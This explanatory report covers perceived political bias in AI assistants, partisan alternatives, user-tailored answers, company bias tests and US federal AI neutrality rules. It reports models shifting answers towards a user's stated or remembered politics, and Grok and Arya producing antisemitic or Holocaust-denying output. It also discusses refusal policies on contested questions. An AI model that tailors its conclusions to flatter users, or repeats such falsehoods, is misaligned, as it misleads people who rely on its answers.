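Some of them probably went to Claude, which overtook ChatGPT as the top AI app in Apple's US App Store during the boycott. But an app store ranking reflects recent downloads, and people can download one assistant without deleting another. YouGov (2026) asks consumers which assistant they prefer among those they would consider using. Between February and July, ChatGPT's score fell by 5.9 points and Claude's rose by only 0.8. Gemini gained 6.8 points and Microsoft's Copilot gained 3.0. Most of the movement was therefore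 between large mainstream assistants, and quality, price or bundling could explain it just as well as politics could.

Hirschman saw a boycott as a mixture of exit and voice, because boycotters leave a firm in order to change it and may return if it does. QuitGPT fits that description. Altman announced that OpenAI was working to add clarifications to the agreement, and that the Pentagon had affirmed that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would not use OpenAI's services under it. In *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview published by Psst.org, the organisers credit pressure from the public and from OpenAI's employees. Outsiders cannot tell how much either contributed.

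OpenAI's concession and much of the complaint concerned a contract. The organisers object to whom the company funds and supplies, and their published reasons don't include slanted answers. Their objection is close to perceived capture but not the same, and changing how ChatGPT discusses immigration would not bring back people who left over donations.

More people on the left may also leave their assistants in the future. John Gerzema of The Harris Poll told Axios that the public had seen big technology companies as progressive for a decade, but that AI companies other than Anthropic had "all shifted to the right". So far, liberals who leave seem to go to another mainstream assistant whose maker they respect more, whereas conservatives have had several products designed for them.

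### Whether the alternatives deliver

Grok has sometimes disappointed conservatives who chose it for its politics. Soon after the 2024 election, Altman asked Grok whether Trump or Kamala Harris would make the better president. According to Futurism, it picked Harris, citing abortion rights and the economic risks of Trump's policies. A year later, a writer at the conservative site PJ Media (2025) showed it sample ballots on election day. Grok supported a Democratic redistricting measure in California, and the writer accused it of "extreme pro-Democrat bias".

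Each complaint is based on one conversation, and Altman sells a competing product. But the complaints are consistent with the blind ratings from 2025, in which Americans of both parties rated Grok as left-leaning.

Grok's users have an unusual form of voice, because they can complain to its owner on X and he sometimes changes the answer. In July 2025, for example, its reply about threats to Western civilization was replaced overnight. Brookings also cites a *New York Times* comparison of the versions released that May and July, which found that answers to more than half of the political questions had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. A conservative user might welcome the changes, but someone who left ChatGPT to escape editorial control has moved to an assistant whose owner exercises it in public and may one day disagree with them.

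Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written by xAI's model, is another example of the difference between moving right and becoming neutral. xAI presents it as less biased than Wikipedia. In *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, Koch and Posztos (2026) compared the two encyclopedias' biographies of 1,614 Democratic and Republican politicians. For nine in ten Republicans, Grokipedia's version read as if a more conservative author had written it. For Democrats, this was true only about half the time, as expected by chance.

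Among 1,022 politicians with voting records in Congress, the more conservative the politician was, the more conservative the article's apparent author was, and this relationship was about twice as steep on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia. This isn't evidence that Grokipedia is less biased overall, though a reader who finds Wikipedia unfair to conservatives may consider it a correction. Koch and Posztos also tested whether Grokipedia served its owner's interests, and found no additional favour towards Republicans in races where Musk's political committee had spent money. Their approach is a useful model for other studies because it tests whether anyone in particular benefits, as well as whether the text leans politically.

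Arya gives conservative answers, but not reliably. In Brookings' tests it rated Republicans 70 out of 100 and Democrats 20, while nearly every other chatbot rated them equally or declined. When the researchers repeated their quiz questions, its answers to 42.5% of them varied, and it sometimes scrambled the words in its replies. Gab's chief executive, Andrew Torba, had told users that it was "the only model to consistently test on the right-wing quadrant" of a political quiz, but in the *Washington Post* test Arya often gave only the left-leaning position.

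Assistants with fewer filters can also produce more falsehoods. Blue Square Alliance Against Hate found that Arya had generated replies disputing the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust and presenting the October 7 attack on Israel as a false-flag operation. When Grok produced antisemitic posts in July 2025, Torba welcomed them as a "brief glimpse of an uncensored Grok" and advertised Arya as permanently uncensored.

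Truth Search, whose answers scored left of centre despite its conservative sources, often cites articles with little connection to the question. When asked about public funding for broadcasters, it cited one article on the subject and others about the House January 6 committee and the Chinese Communist Party.

Several of these products also depend on the companies their customers may be trying to avoid. Gippr ran on OpenAI's technology, and Truth Search runs on Perplexity. Grok Bot, an agent SpaceX launched in August 2026 for office tasks such as processing invoices, will use Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 among other models (Constantin, 2026, *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk*). By October it had 800,000 paid weekly users, twice as many as in September, and businesses were the fastest-growing group (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Grok Bot is growing fast*). Those businesses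 seem not to mind which company's model processes their invoices, but a person who pays for a different political outlook has more reason to ask which model a product uses.

### An experiment with politically matched chatbots

If assistants divided by party, people might believe only the one on their own side. He, Horne and Nevo (2026) tested this in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, with 705 Americans in two studies. They built a left-leaning and a right-leaning chatbot, both on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. They told each chatbot to express its side's principles and let it search only that side's news outlets, but they also told both to cite fact-checking sites such as Snopes where possible.

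Participants first rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale. Four were true and four were false, with two of each favouring each party. Participants then discussed each headline with one of two chatbots, which had to begin with a verdict of true, false or unverifiable, and rated their trust again. In the first study, 412 people used both chatbots in random order, discussing four headlines with each. In the second, 293 people chose one chatbot and used it for all eight. The researchers never called the chatbots liberal or conservative, but they showed participants examples of the outlets each one used, such as *The Guardian* and MSNBC for one and Fox News and Breitbart for the other.

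| Average change in trust | First study (both chatbots) | Second study (chosen chatbot) |
|---|---|---|
| True headline, chatbot called it true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| False headline, chatbot called it false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| True headline, chatbot called it false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False headline, chatbot called it true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

Correct verdicts raised trust in true headlines and lowered it in false ones, even when the chatbot's politics differed from the participant's. A mismatch mattered mainly for true headlines that were politically unwelcome. Trust in those rose less if participants saw the chatbot as far from their own politics than if they saw it as moderately distant. He and colleagues found no such effect for false headlines, where a liberal chatbot could reduce a conservative's trust about as much as a conservative chatbot could.

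Wrong verdicts also changed people's minds. When a chatbot called a true headline false, trust fell by about as much as it rose after a correct verdict. Errors were fairly rare, partly because of the fact-checking sites. The left-leaning chatbot correctly labelled 88% to 91% of true headlines and 90% to 91% of false ones, compared with 80% to 86% and 85% to 91% for the right-leaning one. A partisan assistant that wasn't required to use those sites could easily do worse, and its customers might believe it anyway.

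Given a choice of chatbot, liberals picked their own side more often than conservatives did. Among liberals, 88.8% chose the left-leaning chatbot, as did 75.4% of moderates, while 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. More than a third of conservatives therefore chose the chatbot that relied on left-leaning outlets. That would fit the small audience for partisan-branded assistants, but participants had no neutral option, and people might choose differently for everyday use than for a 20-minute paid study.

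The result seems to conflict with DiGiuseppe and Robison's finding that a warning about political bias made ChatGPT less persuasive, but differences in study design could explain this. In their experiment, He and colleagues showed people which outlets a chatbot used but never accused it of bias. Their chatbots also checked single news items, while DiGiuseppe and Robison's argued against beliefs that people already held about the economy. A famous brand's reputation may also affect how people respond. In a separate experiment with 1,592 Americans, *@Grok Is This True?* reports that reactions to Grok's fact-checks divided by party when people knew that Grok had written them, while reactions to Perplexity's did not.

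A market divided by party might therefore do more harm by keeping people from consulting the other side's assistant than by making them disbelieve it. Participants in the first study had to use the other side's chatbot, and most of them learned something from it. Customers who had chosen a partisan assistant would rarely consult the other one, so their own assistant's errors would go uncorrected and be hard to notice. On X, Grok and Perplexity gave the same verdict on a post only 52.6% of the time, and in 13.6% of cases one called a claim true and the other called it false. A user who asks only one of them never sees the disagreement. A single assistant that lets users choose a viewpoint could create the same risk, unless the factual part of its answer stays the same for every viewpoint.

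## Choosing how an assistant answers contested questions

When a contested question depends on values, the safest default is to present the main positions. If it depends on facts that experts have established, the assistant should report their conclusion and how they reached it. The riskiest policy is to change the substance of an answer to suit the user's politics, and ChatGPT already seems to do this slightly.

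People rarely ask an assistant directly for a political verdict. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyzed 250,000 conversations from one week and found that about 5.75% of American conversations on Claude.ai touched on politics, public policy or social issues. Only about 0.01% asked whom or what to vote for. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that the political share rose to about 10% on Election Day, and that users were much more likely to want help deciding on judicial races and ballot measures than on prominent contests. An answering policy therefore matters most for ordinary requests for information, and for votes on which people have few other sources of information.

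### Five policies for two questions

People's views on whether abortion should be legal depend largely on what they think a foetus is owed and what the state may demand of a pregnant woman. Whether childhood vaccines cause autism is a factual question, and researchers have shown that they don't, but a distrustful group rejects that finding. The table shows how an assistant might handle each question under five policies.

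| Policy | Should abortion be legal? | Do childhood vaccines cause autism? |
|---|---|---|
| Decline | Refuses to discuss it | Refuses, and suggests asking a doctor |
| Present the main sides | Gives the arguments for legal abortion, for a ban and for positions in between | Gives the researchers' and the sceptics' claims equal standing |
| Report expert consensus with its grounds | Gives medical risks and the effects of past laws, but no verdict | Says no, describes the studies and names the real side effects |
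| Adapt to the user | Favours legal abortion for a progressive and a ban for a conservative | Says no to most people and "possibly" to a sceptic |
| Let the user choose a viewpoint | Makes the case the user asks for, labelled as one side's case | Sets out the sceptics' case on request, with its errors marked |

A policy of declining is easy to apply equally, and a bank whose assistant explains mortgages could reasonably decline both questions. A general assistant that declines fails people who came for information, such as a student who has to write about both sides of the abortion debate or a parent worried about vaccines. A vaccine sceptic may also take the silence as a sign that the company has something to hide. Signs that the policy is failing include uneven refusals, such as writing an essay for abortion rights but not one against them, and users rewording the question until they get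 an answer.

Presenting the main sides is arguably the best default for questions about abortion law, because it informs readers without the developer endorsing a position. It will still annoy people who believe that abortion kills a child and people who consider it a basic right, since both may object to hearing the matter treated as debatable. Presenting only two sides can also leave out views that fit neither party's slogans, such as the teaching of many rabbis that Jewish law requires an abortion when a pregnancy threatens the woman's life. The policy has failed if people who hold a view don't recognise the assistant's account of it, or if the assistant says little more than that the issue is complex.

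Reporting the consensus suits the vaccine question if the assistant also gives the evidence for it. A parent who distrusts health agencies learns little from hearing that they agree. The assistant could explain that Danish researchers followed more than 650,000 children and found no more autism among those who had the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine than among those who hadn't. It should also mention that the vaccine can cause fever and, very rarely, severe allergic reactions, because a sceptic who knows about these will notice if they are missing. This approach will still put off some people who reject the consensus, but in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, people moved towards the economists' view even after a warning that ChatGPT was biased against their party.

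This policy fails when the assistant cites authority without giving reasons, or treats a scientific consensus as if it settled a policy question. Immunologists can say what happens to infection rates when vaccination falls, but whether a school may exclude unvaccinated children is a question of values. Similarly, an assistant would be presenting a moral view as a finding if it offered medical associations' support for legal abortion as the answer to the abortion debate, or an embryology textbook as proof that abortion is wrong. Either response would alienate people on the other side.

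An assistant can adapt to users by starting from their concerns. A Catholic parent may want to know about vaccines grown in cell lines that originally came from aborted foetuses, while a parent on the left may worry more about drug companies' profits. Answering each parent's concern is good teaching, but changing the conclusion to match their politics is telling them what they would like to hear. This approach may alienate nobody until users compare their answers.

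Letting users choose an assistant's viewpoint makes it clear to them that they are getting one side. This suits debaters, speechwriters and anyone who wants to understand an opponent. It may alienate people who think some views deserve no help, and people whose own view isn't offered, which is likely if the only options are "liberal" and "conservative". The clearest sign of failure is that the assistant's factual claims change with the viewpoint. An assistant can explain why some parents distrust vaccines, and even write their case, without inventing a study. Users may also forget a setting they chose months ago, or share a screenshot that doesn't show it, so the answer itself should name the viewpoint.

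### False balance and its opposite

False balance means presenting a settled fact as though informed opinion were divided over it, which is tempting because it can look fair. The neutral-stance instruction that Stanford Graduate School of Business describes won more trust, but the researchers had tested it mostly on questions of value. If a developer applied the same instruction to vaccines, an answer that begins "experts and critics disagree" might lead some sceptical parents to trust the assistant more, but it would leave them less well informed. Parents who already knew the evidence would have a new reason to distrust the assistant.

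An assistant that calls a value question settled loses trust without becoming more accurate. Suppose it answers that abortion should obviously be legal, or that it obviously shouldn't. Users who agree may find the answer refreshingly honest, but the question has no factually correct answer, and everyone else can now see which side the assistant is on.

A developer can also treat an open factual question as settled. In February 2021 Facebook began removing posts that claimed people had made the COVID-19 virus, and in May it dropped the rule as the possibility of a laboratory origin was taken more seriously. People who had suspected the company of enforcing an official line could point to the reversal as evidence. On such questions, the assistant should describe the range of expert opinion and how confident the experts are.

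Many contested questions combine a factual part and a value part, which an assistant should separate. "Should my child's school require vaccines?" contains a factual part about safety and a value part about parents' authority. The abortion debate also involves factual claims, such as that abortion causes breast cancer, which medical organisations reject. Some people on the left reject the scientific consensus that approved genetically modified foods are as safe to eat as conventional ones. An assistant shouldn't soften the factual answer in either case.

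### What the companies' rules require

OpenAI's Model Spec tells the assistant to present the main sides and let the user choose. Its rules, as listed in thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, include "Assume an objective point of view" and "Present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum". OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) also rules out declining contested questions as a general policy, saying that no idea is inherently off limits for discussion unless the model would be causing significant harm.

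OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes between defaults that a model may adjust to fit the context, such as tone, and defaults that only an explicit instruction can override, including objectivity and truthfulness. Users can therefore ask ChatGPT for the case against abortion, but ChatGPT isn't supposed to infer from earlier conversations that they would prefer it. OpenAI also promises never to intentionally compromise objectivity through its own standing instructions in products such as ChatGPT. That promise doesn't cover assistants that other businesses build on OpenAI's models.

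In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks for balanced information and neutral wording on questions where reasonable people disagree because of their values or because the evidence is ambiguous. By default, Claude doesn't volunteer opinions on divisive issues. Anthropic says in the constitution that this reticence doesn't permit false balance, and asks Claude to state clear evidence plainly even when some people won't welcome it. On Claude.ai, Anthropic also gives Claude a standing instruction to engage even-handedly with different viewpoints.

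Google's public guidance for the Gemini app is less detailed about politics. Google asks Gemini to follow users' instructions without expressing its own opinions unless they tell it to. In one of Google's examples, a user requests arguments that the moon landing was fake. Gemini should explain that the claim is false, then say why some people believe it and what they argue. The same approach would work for false claims about vaccines.

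Under all three companies' rules, an assistant should present the different positions on abortion and say that vaccines don't cause autism. The rules are less helpful for deciding whether a question calls for several positions or one factual answer, and suspicion of the developer is likely to start with those decisions. Companies that sell to US federal agencies must also meet the government's neutrality terms.

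### How the companies test themselves

OpenAI's October 2025 test used about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics. Their wording ranged from charged liberal to charged conservative. GPT-5 graded the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying the user's political language, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully, and refusing without good reason.

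Anthropic tests even-handedness with 1,350 paired requests across 150 topics and nine kinds of task. A Claude model grades whether the two answers in each pair have comparable depth and quality. Fortune (2025) reported the first scores, and *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (The Stochastic Parrot, 2026), from a website run largely by machine, covers the latest. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) addresses the wider question of whether OpenAI's models follow the Model Spec, using 596 prompts that cover every section that applies to text.

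| Test | Measure | Scores | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Bias, from 0 (none) to 1 | o3 0.138; GPT-4o 0.107; GPT-5 models about 30% lower than earlier ones | OpenAI |
| Anthropic, November 2025 | Even-handedness | Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%; GPT-5 89%; Llama 4 66% | Fortune |
| OpenAI, March 2026 | Compliance with the whole Model Spec | GPT-4o 72%; GPT-5 Thinking 89%; GPT-5.4 Thinking 87% | Guo and Wolfe |
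| Anthropic, September 2026 | Even-handedness, without Claude.ai's standing instructions | Claude Mythos 5 94.9%; Claude Mythos 5.1 98.3% | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, October 2026 | Even-handedness | Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 99% | The Stochastic Parrot |

Claude Mythos 5.1's scores improved, mainly on requests for humorous stories that argue a political position and requests to persuade the user of one. It also refused 2.1% of the political requests, compared with 5.1% for Mythos 5. Both changes matter to a user who wants an assistant to argue a particular side.

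Inaccuracy is not among the five faults OpenAI checks for, so an answer that politely treated whether vaccines cause autism as an open question could avoid all five. Anthropic's measure has a related problem. If a pair of requests set a true claim against a false one, equally persuasive answers would be a form of false balance. A score near 100% is therefore desirable only when both sides deserve an equally strong case. Developers should have specialists score factual accuracy separately.

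OpenAI also estimates that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most of those responses have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political responses is higher. If politics made up the same share of ChatGPT's responses as of Claude's American conversations, fewer than about one political response in 575 would show signs of bias. That is still rare, but the estimate relies on OpenAI's own grader. It is based on real traffic, whereas the 500 test questions included deliberately provocative ones. Charged liberal questions reduced the models' objectivity more than charged conservative ones did.

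In Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the even-handedness scores that Claude and GPT-5 gave correlated at 0.86, which is close but leaves room for disagreement. Anthropic found that GPT-5 accepted some evasive answers. GPT-5 also sometimes passed a pair of answers when one side had received a noticeably better argument with better evidence. Readers whose side received the weaker argument would probably notice the difference.

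Small tests can't settle such disagreements. The Stochastic Parrot ran 36 pairs with an AI judge from outside Anthropic, which passed two Claude models on 34 to 36 of them. Even a model that passed all 36 could have a true pass rate of about 90%. Guo and Wolfe's 596 prompts cover 225 requirements, an average of fewer than three prompts each, so a model's overall score is weak evidence of how it handles politics. Because both tests use AI graders, they measure slant without showing how slanted people think the answers are.

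### Answers that change with the asker

In April 2026 Törnberg and Schimmel tested how much six models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek changed their answers for different people. The models answered multiple-choice political questions, sometimes after a sentence such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question". The experiment produced 30,990 responses. For the 500 Pew survey questions that most divided the parties, the researchers checked whether each answer was closer to those of real Democrats or real Republicans. On 30 of the questions they also asked the models which answer the person wanted to hear.

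| Asker's introduction | Answers closer to Democrats' (range across models) | Model thought the asker wanted the Democrats' answer (average) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70–77% | 75% |
| "Progressive Democrat" | 85–93% | 87% |
| "Conservative Republican" | 14–43% | 19% |

The conservative introduction lowered the share of Democratic-leaning answers by 28 to 62 percentage points, while the progressive one raised it by 10 to 17. Part of the difference is a ceiling effect, since a model that already gives Democratic-leaning answers to three questions in four has little room to move further that way. Törnberg and Schimmel also argue that the models infer who is asking even without an introduction. When prompted to describe the person behind a question that had no introduction, the models described a researcher, pollster or academic 94% of the time. The lean that such tests measure may therefore come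 partly from answers tailored to please that kind of person.

The models may instead have treated the introduction as an instruction to answer like a conservative. The researchers accept that this probably explains some of the effect, but note that the models furthest to the left at the start moved furthest to the right (a correlation of 0.80). This is weak evidence against the instruction explanation, because there were only six models and a model that starts further left has further to move to reach the same position. In any case, few people introduce themselves to an assistant this way.

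*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, describes an audit of ChatGPT in conditions closer to ordinary use. In the last days before the 2026 midterms, a browser extension sent election questions through the personal accounts of 160 ChatGPT users in five US states with competitive Senate races. It sent them twice with ChatGPT's memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. The researchers asked participants about their politics but didn't pass the answers to ChatGPT. Two AI judges, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, then rated each reply from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side) without information on whether memory was on.

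With memory on, replies moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations. A reply with memory also differed from one without it by roughly 0.1 points more, on the seven-point scale, than two replies without memory differed from each other. ChatGPT told users outright how to vote in only 2 of 576 replies to requests for voting advice. The sources and tone hardly changed, so the slant seems to have come from what the replies emphasised.

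That is far smaller than the shift in the questionnaire experiment, and a reader would probably not notice it in one reply. The results are preliminary, and the true effect could be larger or smaller. A model often has access to a user's full name and approximate location even with memory off, so the comparison replies may have been slightly personalised. Participants could also hide parts of a reply before sharing it.

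The shift is small, but it is in tension with OpenAI's rule that only an explicit instruction should override objectivity. OpenAI says the Model Spec covers the model rather than the whole product, and it counts memory among the product's other features. Users don't experience the model and memory separately. If memory changes what ChatGPT emphasises about a Senate candidate, OpenAI should test and explain that change as part of its political policy.

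Adapting answers to the user has some benefits. An assistant that knows a user runs a small farm can explain a tariff through the price of fertiliser, and the user may learn more from that than from a general answer. Users may also be happier with replies that favour their own views. But suppose two sisters with opposite politics ask about the same ballot measure, and each gets a summary that leads with her own side's best argument. Even if every sentence is true, when they compare summaries both will have reason to think that the assistant flatters people, and either may wonder what else it has adjusted. A reporter with two accounts could show millions of people the same thing.

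No published experiment seems to have measured how people react when they learn that an assistant answers users of different parties differently, so any estimate of the damage to trust is a guess. A researcher could show people two replies, tell half of them that the replies went to users of different parties, and then measure trust. Until someone does, developers have good reason to adapt vocabulary and examples to the user but keep the facts, the list of positions and the space given to each the same for everyone. This matters most for vaccines, because an assistant that adapted its conclusion to the user's views would give a false answer to the parents most likely to act on it.

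### A procedure for choosing a policy

1. Classify the question, splitting it if necessary. Ask whether two people who agreed on all the facts could still disagree. If they could, that part depends on values. For a factual part, check whether independent researchers, in different countries and with different funders, have reached the same conclusion. If they haven't, treat it as open. Have people from opposing groups classify the question too, because the developer's staff may share an assumption that they can't see.
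2. Pick a policy for each part. Present the main positions on values, and argue a single side only when the user explicitly asks. Report a settled fact with its grounds, and explain why some people doubt it. For an open fact, give the range of expert opinion. Decline only if the question is outside the purpose of a specialised assistant or an answer would cause serious harm.
3. Publish the reason. For each disputed topic, a short note should state how the developer classified it, why, and what would change the classification. OpenAI argues that a public target helps people tell whether a behaviour is "a bug or a feature". A reader who dislikes the vaccine answer can then at least see that the developer applied the same rule to genetically modified food.
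4. Test the answer on readers from opposing groups, following the procedure for measuring perceived slant. On abortion, ask supporters and opponents of legal abortion whether the answer states their own view as they would. On vaccines, check whether readers came away with the right conclusion and whether doubters felt that the answer took them seriously. If one side finds the abortion answer unfair, rewrite it. If doubters dislike the vaccine answer, change the explanation or the tone but keep the conclusion. Then repeat both questions with memory on and off, and from users who state different politics, to see whether the substance stays the same.

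## Government rules that require neutral AI

Since July 2025 the US government has told its agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and politically neutral. The rules cover what agencies buy, not the assistants people use at home. Nobody seems to have published evidence on whether the rules have changed public perceptions of political capture. The order behind the rules names several ideas associated with the left as examples of bias and none associated with the right, so it could reassure some conservatives while giving progressives a new reason for suspicion.

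### What the order and the memorandum require

Trump signed Executive Order 14319 on 23 July 2025. The official text, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), sets out two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, bars models from manipulating answers "in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). It also bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's output.

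The order's ban on built-in judgments targets hidden slant more than open slant, because it exempts judgments that the user asks for or can readily see. An official who requests the best case against a tariff can therefore get a one-sided answer. A vendor could apparently also sell a model with a declared viewpoint, as long as users could easily find the declaration. The order lets vendors disclose such judgments by sharing the system prompt (the standing instructions that users normally don't see), specifications or test results.

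The White House budget office, OMB, turned the order into instructions for agencies in December 2025. Its memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), repeats both principles but leaves out the words "such as DEI". Agencies had to include terms on the principles in all new contracts for language models and add them to existing ones where practicable. By 11 March 2026 they also had to update their purchasing policies and give staff a way to report answers that break the principles. The memorandum expires after two years unless OMB decides otherwise.

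Every vendor must supply four things:

- an acceptable use policy
- a summary of the model, system or data, which often covers training, known risks and test scores
- guidance for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles

An agency that wants more assurance, for example about a chatbot for the public, can also ask for system prompts, the kinds of output that filters block, and the methods and results of the vendor's bias tests. It can ask what the vendor changed to satisfy a foreign government, or what a reseller changed in another company's model.

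The OMB memorandum lets agencies request bias tests from AI vendors but doesn't require them to, so the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* overstated the minimum when it reported that vendors would have to measure and disclose political bias. An agency could follow the memorandum without seeing a system prompt or any measure of political slant. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* called the guidance "relatively limited" and noted that it doesn't rule out any particular model.

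If a vendor breaks the terms and refuses to fix the problem, the agency can terminate the contract for default. Under the order, the vendor must then pay the costs of taking the model out of service. To support termination, OMB tells agencies to make the requirements a condition of eligibility and payment. The memorandum exempts national security systems, although it encourages agencies to apply the principles there too. It also exempts models under free, open-source licences and AI that contractors use incidentally for their own administration.

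### The Energy Department's version

The Department of Energy published its instructions, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), in May, about two months after the deadline. The contract clause defines neutrality as not systematically favouring or disfavouring "any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" by default. Users can still ask for a particular perspective.

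Vendors must test for political bias, with pairs of matching prompts where feasible, and check each year that the system still complies. They must also warn the department before making changes likely to affect neutrality. If the department finds a material failure, it can notify the vendor and set a deadline for fixing it at the vendor's expense. If the vendor doesn't fix it in time, the department can withhold payment, stop using parts of the system, record the failure in the vendor's performance history or end the contract.

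The Energy Department's clause is stricter than the order's ban on built-in judgments, which covers only what developers do intentionally. Under the clause, a political lean that a model picked up from its training text could also be a breach. Most conversational models would probably have trouble meeting this standard if the department judged them by Rozado's measures.

The definition also conflicts with truth-seeking if officials read it literally. Suppose an employee asks whether burning fossil fuels warms the climate. The truthful answer is yes, which "disfavours" the viewpoint of people who reject it. The clause gives neither principle priority, so a nervous vendor might wrongly present the question as open. Limiting neutrality to questions of value would remove this conflict.

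The clause covers less than its wording suggests. It applies only where AI is a predominant part of what the department is buying, and it excludes management and operating contracts, under which outside organisations run most of the department's national laboratories. The department says applying the policy to research is too complex for now and promises further guidance.

### A year of revisions

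The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's main purchasing agency, had more difficulty and published two drafts of a standard clause before settling on a third version. The table starts with the March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) describes the June draft, and *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes the final clause.

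| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor's duty | "Commercial efforts" to ensure that the system follows both principles | Ensure that it does | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity |
| Ideology | Bans manipulation in favour of dogmas "such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" | Bans manipulation in favour of "ideological dogma" in general | Drops the ban on partisan or ideological judgments |
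| Government's own tests | At any time, with no duty to reveal them | At any time, but GSA must reveal them if it penalises a contractor for bias | May still cover "unsolicited ideological content" |
| Cost of removing the model after termination | Contractor pays reasonable costs | Contractor pays, up to a percentage that GSA sets in advance | Contractor pays, up to 25% of the affected order |

The March draft also left out the exception for judgments that users request. Read literally, the draft could have stopped an official from asking an AI for a partisan speech to analyse.

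Vendors mainly objected that nobody could guarantee what the clause required. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, asked GSA to require only commercially reasonable efforts. Another industry group argued that contractors who sell access to someone else's model "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Palantir, a data analysis company with large government contracts, asked GSA to withdraw the rule.

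The final clause took effect on 19 October. GSA issued it as a temporary departure from its regulations, and one law firm expects formal rulemaking to follow (*GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*). The clause is softer, but the executive order still tells agencies to buy only models that follow both principles. On 20 October, the Pentagon issued a memorandum describing compliance with the White House directives as mandatory. The memorandum gives purchasing staff template language that they can adapt to each contract, Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements to support Trump’s ‘truth-seeking’*. A vendor could therefore face different definitions of neutrality from the Energy Department, GSA and the Pentagon.

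There seem to be no public reports of an agency ending a contract because a model broke the principles. The government's best-known dispute with an AI company, Anthropic, was over a different issue. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* reports that the administration ordered agencies to stop using the company's technology after a clash over whether the Pentagon could use it for "all lawful purposes".

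Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke" company, according to *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026), a summary of foreign press reports by the Taiwanese news service 商傳媒. Anthropic sued, and Trump later said that he no longer considered it a threat to national security. Other vendors may have concluded that a political label can endanger their federal business, though the episode doesn't show how agencies would enforce the neutrality rules.

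### Reasons to want such rules

The problem that the order addresses is real. Even Democrats rated most companies' models as left-leaning in the blind comparisons. *PoliticsBench* (2026), which tests models in role-played conversations, gave seven of eight models average scores between 19 and 39 on a scale from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). The eighth, Grok, leaned slightly right, but not by a statistically significant amount.

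The order also cites an AI model that got plain facts wrong by changing the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders in pictures. Brookings describes a similar incident with Google's Gemini and thinks it may have come from overcorrecting for racial bias in training. A teacher who wanted a picture of the Constitutional Convention would have had reason to complain, whatever their politics.

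A government also has a stronger duty to be neutral than a private company. People who dislike ChatGPT's politics can switch to another assistant, but someone applying for a disability benefit can't choose another benefits agency. Taxpayers of every party pay for the agency's assistant. The order uses a version of this argument to justify its limits, saying the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private marketplace but has an obligation as a buyer.

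Supporters can also point out that the exception for visible judgments should protect the left as well as the right. *From Bias Mitigation to Bias Negotiation* (2026) mentions a leaked system prompt in which Musk's xAI told its model to "avoid any answers that are woke". If users couldn't see that instruction, it would break the neutrality principle just as a hidden instruction to promote DEI would. How an agency handled such a prompt would be a good test of whether it applied the rule evenly.

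Disclosure could be the rules' most useful feature, because outsiders could check vendors' claims. So far, vendors give the documents to the agency, not to the public. GSA's March draft even required the government to keep vendors' confidential documents secret unless the law said otherwise. *Prompt Governance?* (2026) identifies another gap. The federal framework treats system prompts as optional documents to inspect and leaves them out of its list of model evaluations. But reading an instruction to be neutral doesn't show whether the model follows it. Agencies could close both gaps by publishing the prompts, the bias tests and the results.

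### Who decides what is neutral

The order describes DEI as including "critical race theory, transgenderism, unconscious bias, intersectionality, and systemic racism". These ideas are all associated with the left, and the order has no matching list of ideas associated with the right, such as Christian nationalism or the claim that immigrants are replacing the native population. A reader who accepts the principle of neutrality could still see the choice of examples as partisan.

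Some of the listed ideas also involve factual questions. Researchers have sent employers matching job applications under names common among Black or white Americans, and have often found that the applications with "white" names get more replies. The difference in replies is a factual finding, even if people can dispute whether to call it "systemic racism". Under the truth-seeking principle, a model should report it, but a cautious vendor might fear that doing so would look like DEI.

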